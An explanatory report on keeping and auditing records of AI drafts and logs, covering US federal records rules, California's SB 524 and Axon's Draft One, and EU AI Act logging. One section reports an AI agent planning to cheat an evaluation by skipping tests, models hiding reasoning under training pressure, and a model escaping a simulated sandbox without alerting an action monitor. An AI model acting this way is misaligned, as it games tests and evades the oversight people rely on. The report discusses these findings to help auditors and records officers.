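The email tx-23 is enough to disprove the firm's claim. To prove it, the auditor would have to account for every email the claim covers. Zhao sets three conditions for that.

The auditor first needs coverage, meaning evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. A log outside the agent's control, such as the gateway's, can provide it. Zhao's proof uses two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sent only approved emails. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both, so an auditor who has only that log can't declare the claim true.

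The second condition is that an independent record must tie the approval to the particular recipient and attachment. A click in the agent's own window doesn't meet this condition. The third is that auditors must test separately whether a log is complete and whether anybody has altered it. For example, the agent's log passes its signature and hash checks even though it omits the fourth email, which the gateway delivered.

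In the benefits office, the city's mail server records could show that the landlord received the payslips, regardless of what the agent's log contains. The caseworker's click would prove little unless the approval record identified the landlord and the attachments. Even perfect logs would not show whether the caseworker had read the address before clicking, and Zhao accepts that logs cannot show what an approver understood.

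The scheme's proofs assume that the independent record is accurate and that the agent's team can't change it. In Zhao's example, different teams within one firm keep the three logs, but a small city may have a single technician in charge of everything. Nobody has yet tested the method on real cases with known violations. The independent record can be small, though. To reveal the landlord's email, the mail server needs to record only the sender, recipient, time and a hash of the attachment, so the city wouldn't have to store another copy of the payslips.

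### What reasoning text can prove

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the payslip case, that text might mention that the landlord had asked for all correspondence, which would give the investigator a strong lead within minutes. Ezell and colleagues cite a real case in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning text contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone worked far worse than monitoring its reasoning text.

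Researchers have known for years that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete account of how it reaches its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) acknowledges this but still argues for using that reasoning. Training can also make the reasoning less revealing. Ezell and colleagues describe research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour.

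Newer models also rely less on the text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

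The researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Comparing a household's income with a limit takes a person seconds. Although competition mathematics is a different kind of work, a model that can solve 40-minute problems without written working could probably decide whom to copy into an email without leaving a trace in its reasoning text.

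Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to do this even when told they were being monitored, and thought such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to leave content out, so the study didn't measure how often models do so in ordinary use.

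OpenAI's own research suggests that the trend will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) identifies lower perplexity in the base model, meaning more accurate text prediction, as one factor that makes models better at reasoning without writing it down. Developers pursue lower perplexity anyway because it generally makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through reasoning text to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

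This makes an omission from the saved reasoning text weaker evidence for a model from late 2026 than for one from 2025. If the text mentions the landlord's request, investigators still have a lead they can test by rerunning the agent with and without the email. If it doesn't, they can't conclude that the email had no influence, which was never a safe inference even for the older model. Because the strength of this evidence depends on the model, an archive covering several years should record which model wrote each text.

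Records of actions have weaknesses too. AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts them, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs. An investigator has an easier task than the monitor did, knowing that something went wrong and having days to examine the log. The result therefore supports keeping detailed inputs and tool responses more than it supports giving up on action logs.

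Many organisations can't archive the full reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of providers' documentation, found in May that OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the raw text, and that some of Anthropic's models left it out by default.

A city that saved everything it received from such a provider would have either a model-written summary or nothing. It should label each summary as a summary, because an investigator may otherwise mistake it for the original text.

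## When public records law treats an AI draft as a record

A public body's duty to keep drafts starts with records law. In the United States, an agency first decides whether a draft is a record. If it is, the agency looks up how long it must keep that kind of record. It has to keep many drafts only until the next version exists.

The benefits office belongs to a city, so state law governs its files. But the federal government has published detailed guidance on AI drafts, so suppose for now that the caseworker works for a federal agency.

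### The definition of a federal record

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their policies, decisions and essential transactions. It defines a record as information, in any format, that meets two conditions:

- The agency made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business.
- The agency preserved it, or it is appropriate for preservation, as evidence of the government's activities or because the information in it has value.

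Almost everything a caseworker types or reads at work seems to meet the "made or received" condition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), staff "make" information when they create and record it, by any method, as part of their official duties. They "receive" material when they accept or collect it, regardless of its source or how it reached them. On that reading, the caseworker made the two prompts and received the two drafts.

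The preservation condition is harder to apply. An agency has preserved material if it has filed it systematically, which is a question of fact. Deciding whether material is *appropriate* for preservation requires a judgement about whether the agency should file it because of the evidence it contains, even if no existing filing rule covers it. The Act needs this second alternative because without it an agency could stop a document from becoming a record by never filing it.

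### The National Archives' memorandum

On August 21, 2026, NARA sent agencies its memorandum on applying this definition to AI. An official put the number of AI users across the government at more than 3.4 million in May (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*).

NARA's starting point is that using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. What matters is how the agency creates, keeps and uses the material. The memorandum lists six factors, which are whether the agency:

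- used the material in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it to others
- integrated it into its systems
- had control over it
- must keep it anyway to meet business or legal obligations.

NARA doesn't rank these factors or specify how many an item must satisfy. Its lists of examples are more helpful.

| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
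| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used officially for more than personal convenience | Kept only to refresh the employee's memory |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results that the agency never acts on |
| Meeting notes | Circulated, or serving as the official account of the meeting | Kept for the user's own recollection |
| Logs of queries and results | Captured and used in official business, such as an investigation | Kept for personal convenience, or never acted on |
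| Software | Models, algorithms and code written by or for the agency | Commercial products such as ChatGPT that the agency hasn't significantly modified |

The memorandum also describes two scenarios. In one, an employee asks an AI platform early questions for a white paper and leaves the history switched on in case the answers prove useful. The employee then changes the focus of the paper and never uses, shares or files the answers, so they are probably not records. In the other, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform. Its security department suspects one employee of misusing resources, saves that person's log and uses it in an investigation, which makes the saved log a record.

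Both scenarios are easy to decide because the employee used none of the material in one and the agency plainly used it in the other. Neither involves someone who asks for an AI draft, corrects it and sends the result, although NARA lists first drafts among the common uses of AI.

In the memorandum, NARA also takes the view that an agency has not necessarily "received" information that AI creates and a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains. NARA considers the information received if someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes.

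This looks narrower than the regulation. A caseworker who requests a draft, reads it and works from it has accepted it in the ordinary sense of the word, wherever the provider stores it. The argument also doesn't apply to prompts, which the caseworker made. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, data created for the government's use and under its legal control are federal records, so the status of a stored chat may depend on the agency's contract with the provider. NARA's phrase "not necessarily" is consistent with that.

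The government's rules on other outside services are firmer. NARA's *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* reminds agencies that the Act applies to records on apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, and points out that automated tools can capture every message. The Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies that let staff use an outside email system to preserve the records on it in their own recordkeeping systems. Agencies therefore have a duty to bring in messages and email stored elsewhere, but NARA treats outside storage of chatbot conversations as a reason to doubt that the agency has a record at all. One possible justification is that a message has passed between two people, while only one person may have seen a chat.

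### When an agency may destroy a draft that is a record

An agency can destroy a record only under a schedule that NARA has approved. For short-lived records, that schedule is General Records Schedule 5.2, which covers *transitory records*, which an agency needs only briefly (generally for less than 180 days), and *intermediary records*, which exist to help create a later record. An AI draft that counts as a record will often be an intermediary one.

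As the memorandum summarizes the rule, an intermediary record is one used to create a subsequent record, and the agency can destroy it once that record exists. Item 020 of the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) is stricter in three ways. Creating the later record must be the draft's *sole* purpose. The agency must not need the draft to meet a legal or financial duty, to make or evaluate a decision, or to show how it decided. And if the agency still needs the draft for its work after finishing the final version, it must keep the draft until that need ends.

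An official who read only the memorandum could miss all three conditions. The schedule is what authorises the destruction, so its wording should prevail.

The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives examples of intermediary records, including rough calculations, dictation recordings, and drafts that have no further use, contain no substantial changes or annotations, and aren't needed to document the agency's business. It excludes early versions with comments or other information that shows how the agency reached a decision, if the final record leaves that information out.

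### What survives from the benefits letter

The table applies both stages to the refusal letter. It assumes that only the caseworker saw the drafts and that no lawsuit is expected.

| Item | Is it a record? | When may the agency destroy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompts | Doubtful if they stay with the provider; probably, if an agency system saved them | Normally once the letter exists |
| Uploaded copy of the application form | Probably not, since the original is in the case system | When nobody needs the copy |
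| First draft | Doubtful if it stays with the provider; probably, if an agency system saved it | Normally once the second draft exists |
| Second draft | Probably, because the caseworker pasted it into an agency document and used it | Normally once the letter exists |
| Edit to one paragraph | Probably, if the word processor saved it | Normally once the letter exists |
| Log entry | Not unless the agency captures it and uses it in its work | If it is a record, under the schedules for logs |
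| Final letter | Yes | Under the schedule for letters of that kind |

On the usual reading, the agency has to keep only the letter and the original form. It can lawfully delete every trace of the wrong income limit on the day the letter goes out.

The caseworker's correction changed the explanation but not the result, because the household earned $2,650, which is above both the correct limit of $2,400 and the draft's limit of $2,100. The objection that the second draft and the edit are evidence of decision-making is therefore weak in this case.

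Now suppose the household earned $2,250. Under the limit in the draft, a family that qualified for support would have been refused it, and the caseworker's correction would have reversed that outcome. The approval letter wouldn't show this, so the agency would have a much stronger reason to keep the draft. But the caseworker would have to recognise the difference and save the draft, because a timer that deletes chats would delete it in either case.

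An agency may also have to keep its drafts longer if it decides to audit them. Item 020 doesn't cover records that an agency needs to evaluate decision-making. If the agency planned to compare a sample of 1,000 drafts with the letters that went out, it would need those drafts until the comparison was finished, even though each letter already existed.

### Circulated drafts and the *Armstrong* case

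An agency may have to keep a draft once a colleague has seen it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency must keep working files such as preliminary drafts and rough notes if they meet two conditions. The creator must have made the files available to other employees for an official purpose, such as approval or comment. The files must also contain unique information that adds to a proper understanding of the agency's policies, decisions or actions.

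Suppose the caseworker sent the second draft to a supervisor, who wrote in the margin, "The limit is $2,400. Check this week's other letters for the same mistake." That draft probably meets both conditions, because the note shows the agency knew the problem might be wider. If the supervisor had just softened the opening sentence, the draft would meet only the first condition. A guide from Washington Headquarters Services, a Defense Department support agency, lets staff treat drafts on routine operations as non-records if they contain only corrections or stylistic changes.

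The working-files rule dates from before chatbots, when the creator of a draft was normally a person. If the model counts as the creator of a refusal letter, the caseworker who checks it is an "other" employee, so every AI draft that anybody reads has been circulated. If the model is only a tool, the caseworker is the creator, and the draft isn't circulated until a colleague sees it. The memorandum doesn't discuss this question, but the second reading fits it better, because NARA groups unshared AI results with an employee's own rough notes.

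In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), a case about White House email, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court limited how far an agency can rely on having filed a different version of a document. About 1,300 staff at the Executive Office of the President and the National Security Council had access to email, and their agencies' policy was to print any message that qualified as a record and manage the paper copy.

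The printouts didn't show when each person had opened a message, and they might list the recipient of a message to a distribution list only as "List A". The court held that the electronic message remained a record. The Act exempts only *extra copies* from preservation, and the electronic original wasn't an extra copy because the printout lacked significant information from it.

By the same reasoning, if a draft was a record, filing the final refusal letter doesn't change that, because the letter is not a copy of the draft. An employee who pastes an AI answer into a file without the prompt, the date or the model's name also produces something like the incomplete printout.

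But *Armstrong* doesn't stop an agency from disposing of the benefits draft under item 020. The D.C. Circuit left agencies free to dispose of low-value records with the Archivist's approval, which the schedule provides, and noted that not all "scribbles and off-the-cuff comments" would qualify as records.

The ruling is a greater obstacle to blanket policies. The agencies had argued for wide discretion over what was appropriate for preservation, though they had never surveyed what their email systems contained. The court refused to let them exclude seven years of substantive messages all at once. An agency that declared all its chatbot sessions non-records without examining any would risk the same response. The court also required periodic checks on how employees managed electronic records, which would be hard to do for chats in accounts the agency can't open.

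### Does the memorandum shield decisions from oversight?

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions (*Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, in the online journal Just Security).

This criticism has some force because capture matters under the memorandum. Two employees at different agencies might type the same prompt, get the same answer and rely on it equally, but one agency's software saves the exchange in the agency's own systems while the other's leaves it with the provider. The first agency probably has a record, while the second can argue that it has none. An agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to choose the tool that saves less. The *Armstrong* judges quoted an earlier ruling that Congress knew agencies had an incentive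 to dispose of records of their own mistakes.

In a Mastodon post, Marcum (2026) read the memorandum as making prompts records only if agencies maintain them on their own systems, and added that there seemed to have been no chance to comment on the policy. That reading is slightly stricter than the text. NARA gives its lists as examples of what is *likely*, and accepts that material can be a record even if an agency's retention policies don't cover it. Still, a busy records officer could easily read the memorandum the way Marcum did.

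The best defence of the memorandum is that rough notes were not generally records before AI either. A caseworker who works out how to word a refusal on a notepad can throw the page away. If typing the same thoughts into a chatbot made them a record, their status would depend on the technology rather than the importance of what was written. NARA's factors instead concern how a draft is used, and they include reliance on a draft that nobody circulated. The working-files rule doesn't mention such reliance.

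There is also a practical argument, since agencies would have 17 million new prompts to classify in a single working day if each of the 3.4 million users sent five. When agencies can't clearly determine whether material is a record, the memorandum refers them to a section of the regulations under which they should treat it as one.

The memorandum also protects some of the most consequential prompts. For example, the instructions for sorting Veterans Affairs contracts were part of a program, and NARA lists code written by or for an agency as a likely record. The instructions' status would be less certain if an official had typed them into a chatbot, one contract at a time.

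The comparison with a notepad works well for prompts in which an employee is thinking aloud, but less well for an output that supplies the text of a decision. A reviewer can ask a caseworker about missing notes, but can't reliably recover what the model wrote by running it again. An output that an official relied on should therefore count as a record wherever the provider stores it. The Act's wording seems to allow that, and the memorandum doesn't rule it out, but NARA could have said so plainly.

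The president's own AI chats fall under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act, so none of this settles their status. Dille (2026) reported in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are seeking records of President Trump's AI use.

### State and Australian archives

Public bodies in Washington State treat nearly all work-related AI text as a record, but they let staff discard much of it quickly.

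The University of Washington tells staff that a prompt is a university record even if it sits on an outside company's servers, and that the output is a record the university has received. This is hard to reconcile with NARA's view of passively retained text. But the university also lets staff treat prompts and outputs as transitory drafts, because people should review the output thoroughly and not rely on its accuracy. It tells anyone who does rely on the output to create a substantive record to export it and keep it elsewhere.

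That reasoning depends on how carefully staff review drafts. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation were also supposed to review their drafts, but on average they missed two-thirds of the flawed ones. If staff rely on drafts more than they realise, they will class too many as transitory.

Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) bases retention on what the exchange was about and what it was for. Staff can treat a chat as transitory if they used the model as a sounding board. If they used it to develop an ordinance, the chat follows the retention rules for developing ordinances. Those rules would have covered Kingsland's data centre chats if Kingsland had been in Washington State. The archivists also reject keeping everything, which they call "a strategy for chaos".

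King County's *Generative AI* (2026) shows what this means in practice in the county that includes Seattle. Prompts and outputs about county business are public records, subject to the state's retention and disclosure laws. Copilot Chat deletes them after 30 days, a setting that assumes most of them are transitory. The county warns staff that this storage setting is not the legal retention period, which depends on the task:

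| Use of the AI tool | How long to keep the material |
|---|---|
| Developing policies, budgets and contracts | 6 years |
| Communicating with the public about complaints or requests | 3 years |
| Developing media releases and internal reports | 2 years |
| Brainstorming, drafting and editing | No minimum |

Under these rules, the refusal letter might have to be kept for three years, while the prompts and drafts behind it could be deleted after 30 days as "drafting and editing". But the categories overlap. An employee who asks Copilot to rewrite a contract clause is both editing and developing a contract, and the label chosen determines whether the record has no minimum retention period or must be kept for six years.

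King County employees who want to keep a Copilot chat also have to copy out each prompt and answer themselves before the 30 days are up. They can open an answer in Word instead, but that takes more steps and leaves out the prompt. If nobody realises a chat is important within that time, the county loses it.

The National Archives of Australia also treats AI content that agencies create or receive as records by default. It goes further than the American rules when people barely change a draft. If the model's text is substantial and needs little work, the agency may have to keep it as a major draft, even when the final document is routine.

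In American practice, by contrast, a draft with no substantial changes is one of the easiest to destroy under item 020, because it adds nothing to the final version. The Australian approach gives more weight to how much the model contributed, and it is better suited to checking human review, because an auditor needs the draft to do that.

The Australian advice also includes an easier fallback. If an agency can't capture the prompts and other inputs, it should at least note the sources in the information attached to the record. If it files AI text that nobody has checked, it should label the text as AI-generated and unconfirmed. In the benefits office, a later reader could learn from a one-line note that the letter began as an AI draft based on the application form. The draft's incorrect income limit would appear in the note only if the caseworker added it.

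## Laws that say which drafts and logs must be kept

General records law lets public bodies decide whether to keep an AI draft, but in a few fields the law specifies what must be kept. California makes police agencies keep the first AI draft of a report, and the EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems. Two US rules, on stockbrokers' messages and auditors' files, predate chatbots but apply to some AI text.

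### How Draft One writes a police report

Draft One, made by Axon, writes the first version of a police officer's report from body-camera audio. Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to thousands of US police agencies.

An officer can ask for a draft about five minutes after switching off the camera, once Axon's software has transcribed the audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer chooses one or more recordings, enters the type of incident and the level of the charges, and picks a length of about 200 to 800 words. The officer can also speak or type extra details. A language model then writes a narrative from the transcript and those details.

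The model works from words, so it cannot detect a gesture or a smell that nobody mentioned. It leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer can ask for a longer or shorter version, add details and try again, or discard the draft. An officer who accepts the draft inserts it into an editing window, corrects it and types their name under a statement taking responsibility. Many officers then copy the text into a records system that another company runs.

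Departments can turn on safeguards against careless review. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet the requirement without correcting anything.

### The vanishing draft

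Until late 2025, Axon's Draft One saved neither the AI's first draft nor any later version. When an officer pasted the text into another company's system and closed the browser tab, only the report was left. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that drafts weren't being saved, after examining police records and Axon's manuals and marketing.

Axon's reason for not storing the original draft was legal. In a recorded discussion, its senior product manager for generative AI said the choice was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors' offices. Disclosure here means handing evidence to other parties, such as the defence in a criminal case, which is impossible with a draft that nobody has saved.

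Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, pointing out that nobody expects officers to save every version as they type. EFF replied that Draft One, unlike typing, involves a second author. EFF is right, because only the officer is a witness. If a report describes a threatening gesture, a court needs to know whether the officer saw it or the model inferred it from the audio.

Models do make such inferences. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, recounts a health worker's testimony that an AI note described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. If a police report contained that sort of mistake, a reader without the draft might blame the officer.

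Draft One kept an activity log, but EFF found that it showed little more than when an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because its reports included a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon had an internal list of which reports used the product, and exported part of it for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

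EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, and its broader claim that Axon built the product to defeat audits is an interpretation. The main finding doesn't depend on that claim, because an Axon manager confirmed that the company chose not to store drafts. Some criticism of the logs is out of date, since Axon's 2026 guide describes a report that shows Draft One use across all of a department's officers.

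### What California's SB 524 requires

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces, has five parts:

- Clause (a) requires each agency to have a policy on AI-assisted reports. Every such report must name the AI program, state that AI wrote it fully or in part, and carry the signature of the person who prepared it, confirming that the facts are true.
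- Clause (b) requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It also provides that no draft counts as an officer's statement, only the signed report.
- Clause (c) requires an audit trail, which the agency must keep for the same period. The trail must identify who used the AI and which recordings, if any, went into the report.
- Clause (d) bars the supplier from selling or sharing the agency's information, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. The supplier may still access data to fix faults, reduce bias or improve the system.
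- Clause (e) defines the terms. A first draft is the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence".

The rule about officers' statements protects the police without hiding the draft. Suppose the draft describes a driver running a red light, but in the signed report the light is yellow. A defence lawyer can't present the two as conflicting accounts by the same officer, but the rule doesn't stop the lawyer from using the draft to show what the software got wrong.

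The definition of AI covers only tools that write a narrative from body-camera or car-camera recordings and tools that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. It does not seem to cover using ChatGPT to draft a report from an officer's typed notes, although that draft would be just as useful to an investigator.

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, the state's main association of rank-and-file officers, opposed the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), a summary prepared for the Assembly's vote, reports that the association feared the law would cover spell-checkers, that keeping all drafts would be expensive, and that a disclosure on every page would make sound reports look unreliable. The narrow definition largely resolves the first concern. On cost, legislators had already cut the requirement to a single draft, and the official estimate was possibly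 more than $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or around $250 each. Text is also cheap to store, since a million 800-word drafts would take up about five gigabytes. Events in Arizona later showed that the concern about how courts would treat disclosures was better founded.

### What the law lost on the way

As introduced in February 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required keeping every draft and every change. A March 26 amendment left those duties in place, but by late June the bill required keeping only the first draft. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1294* (2026) proposes a rule between these two versions.

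| | California bill, March 2025 | California law | Virginia bill, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | All drafts before the final report | First draft | First draft |
| Later changes | All changes by the person preparing the report | No requirement | All changes after the first draft |
| Names in the audit trail | Whoever used AI and whoever changed the report | Whoever used AI | Whoever used AI to create or edit the report |
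| Ease of access | Agencies must keep drafts ready to hand | No requirement | No requirement |

An auditor who has the first draft and the signed report can still make the most useful comparison and find which of the model's errors reached the final text. The missing intermediate drafts matter when the auditor needs to know what happened between those two versions.

Suppose an officer stops a car, and the passenger says, "I've had four beers." The AI model's first draft correctly attributes the remark to the passenger. The officer asks for a longer version, and in that draft the model attributes the remark to the driver. The officer misses the mistake and signs the report. An auditor who has only the first draft and the signed report will probably conclude that the officer changed the speaker. Under the March text, the auditor would also have the second draft and could see that the model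 made the change.

The auditor also can't tell who made an edit. If a supervisor removed a sentence about the driver's injuries before approving the report, the comparison would show only that the sentence was gone. Nor can the auditor see the order of the edits, or any sentence that somebody added and later deleted.

There was a practical reason to drop the record of every change. The March text required the AI program to keep that record, but a program can't track changes to text after an officer pastes it into another company's system. The drafts don't pose this problem because the program generates them itself. Legislators could have required agencies to keep every AI draft but not the manual edits. This would have protected the officer in the example at almost no extra cost.

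### What Draft One keeps now

In July 2025, EFF warned that Axon's Draft One couldn't comply with the bill. The public defenders who sponsored the bill told legislators that changing the software's settings would be enough. EFF was right at the time, but Axon scheduled a draft-saving option for December, two months after the governor signed the bill. Axon's earlier choice not to save drafts was evidently not hard to reverse.

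The option to save drafts is off by default so that drafts aren't stored before a department has updated its policies, according to Axon's guide. When a department turns it on, the software saves the original AI text, marked as AI-generated, but not the officer's later edited versions. Staff with permission to run reports can download the drafts as plain text, and the audit trail records each download and deletion.

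It isn't clear which draft the software saves when an officer generates several. The guide describes the saved text both as the initial version and as the one the officer reviews before inserting it. For the passenger's four beers, those are different texts. Saving the initial version would satisfy the statute but make the officer look responsible for the error, while saving the inserted version would explain the error but might not preserve the "first draft" that California requires.

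A larger gap is that Axon doesn't store the details officers speak or type before the model writes the draft. The guide encourages officers to treat these details as an informal memo for their eyes only, and the audit trail records only that the officer added something. If the draft mentions a smell of alcohol and nobody on the recording does, an auditor can't tell whether the officer supplied the detail or the model made it up. SB 524 doesn't fill this gap, because the audit trail it requires covers the user and the recordings but not the prompts.

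A California department could also switch the feature on and still break the law. One setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on. If reports have a longer retention period than recordings, this setting deletes the draft too early, and Axon advises such departments to leave it off. In Axon's own records product, blacking out part of a narrative under a partial court seal deletes the whole original draft unless someone downloads it first.

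SB 524 requires the audit trail to identify the recordings but doesn't itself require the agency to keep them for as long as it keeps the report. Ten years later, an auditor might therefore have the draft and the report but no recordings to check them against.

Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes software the company is building to compare drafts with finished reports and learn each department's preferred style. The software will keep only editing patterns that appear in more than 60% of the pairs, and will delete its working copies within six hours. An auditor could use a similar comparison to look for corrected facts, if the department had kept its drafts.

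### How agencies and other states have responded

Public evidence of compliance is limited. KVPR (2025) reported that Fresno's police were using Draft One. According to Police1, the department said in October 2025 that it already followed many of the new requirements. Those probably didn't include saving first drafts through Draft One, because Axon had not yet released that option.

The San Diego Police Department at first avoided the problem by telling staff not to use any AI program without its approval (San Diego Police Department, 2025). McWhinney (2026) reported in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* that on July 31, 2026, the department asked suppliers for information about report-writing software, for a possible contract worth between $500,000 and $3 million. The request requires that officers keep control of a report's content and structure.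 The law has made AI reports more demanding for the department, but the department is still considering them.

Other states have been slower to require police to keep drafts. Utah required police to disclose AI use before California did, as law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson noted in the Kiowa County Press. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares AI laws in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and lists a duty to keep drafts only for California. Virginia's bill would go further by letting residents sue agencies that break the rules, but a committee postponed it to the next session on February 2, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *VA HB1294* (2026).

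In two Arizona cases from November 2026, police reports disclosed AI use without showing how much the AI had contributed. A Maricopa County court released a man suspected of drunk driving because the AI-generated report made it impossible to determine probable cause, according to *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (Hatchett, 2026). In a domestic violence case from Gilbert, the officer had disclosed using Draft One. The court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the report contained little about how much the AI had contributed.

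Fenzel rejected the most serious charge, aggravated assault. A saved draft would probably not have changed that decision, because the narrative itself described no specific threats, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). The draft could have shown what the AI contributed, but only if the police had sent it to the court with the report. SB 524 requires agencies to keep the draft but does not require them to attach it to the report.

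County prosecutors responded with an email, also covered in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026), that included a template for disclosures. Officers using the template would declare that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from their own investigation. That may be accurate for an officer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a finished report, but it poorly describes Draft One, which selects the facts from a transcript and writes the first account of them. A court would have little way to test the declaration without the first draft.

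### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how a system's operation is logged rather than which documents are kept. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) split the duty to keep those logs between the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

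These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Under that timetable, deployers do not have to keep these logs yet.

The Act might cover an office like the one in the rent case, depending on what the AI does there. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, so a model that compares a household's income with the limit would probably qualify. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, which might include a model that only words the letter after a caseworker has decided. The list doesn't mention police report-writing software by name, so the logging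 rules might not apply to a European version of Draft One at all.

The Act doesn't define "events" or specify whether a log must contain the text of drafts. Article 12 names three purposes for logging: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

On a narrow reading, an entry such as "10:02, letter generated, model version 4, user 17" counts as recording the event. The Act's special rule for remote biometric identification, which includes some facial recognition, supports this reading. It requires logs to include the input data that led to a match, along with the times of use, the database searched and the identities of the people who verified the result. If every log already had to include inputs, lawmakers would have had less reason to list them in this rule.

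The broader reading is based on the purposes of logging. The main danger in a system that writes refusal letters is a false statement in a letter, and a log without the text would do little to identify it. This argument is persuasive for systems whose output is mostly text, but it does not establish a general duty to archive drafts. A provider could also meet the purpose by logging the extracted figures, such as the income and the limit, without the prose.

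Another difficulty is who controls the logs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The firm that builds the recruitment system must comply with the high-risk rules, but it may lack technical information that only the model's developer has. The same problem can arise with logs. If only the developer has a detailed record of what the model received and produced, the recruitment firm and the employer can each say that those logs are outside their control.

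National authorities can ask a provider for the logs. A rejected applicant has no equivalent right under the Act, although Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The six-month minimum may also be too short for both authorities and applicants. If an applicant challenged a refusal after eight months, the logs could already have been lawfully deleted, unless the office had accepted that benefits decisions require a longer period.

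### Brokers' business communications

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep the communications they send and receive about their business, whether or not AI wrote them. This includes internal memos and messages, and any approvals of what the firm sends. Firms must keep these records for three years, and the records must be easily accessible for the first two.

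The rule depends on whether somebody has sent or received a communication. Suppose a broker asks a model to draft an email recommending a bond fund. The first draft promises a guaranteed return, and the broker deletes that promise before sending the email. The firm must keep the email that was sent. If the broker had first sent the draft to a supervisor for approval, the firm would normally have to keep that message too, including the promise. If only the broker saw the draft, it is unclear from the rule's wording whether the firm must keep it, because typing a prompt into a program is not obviously a communication with anyone.

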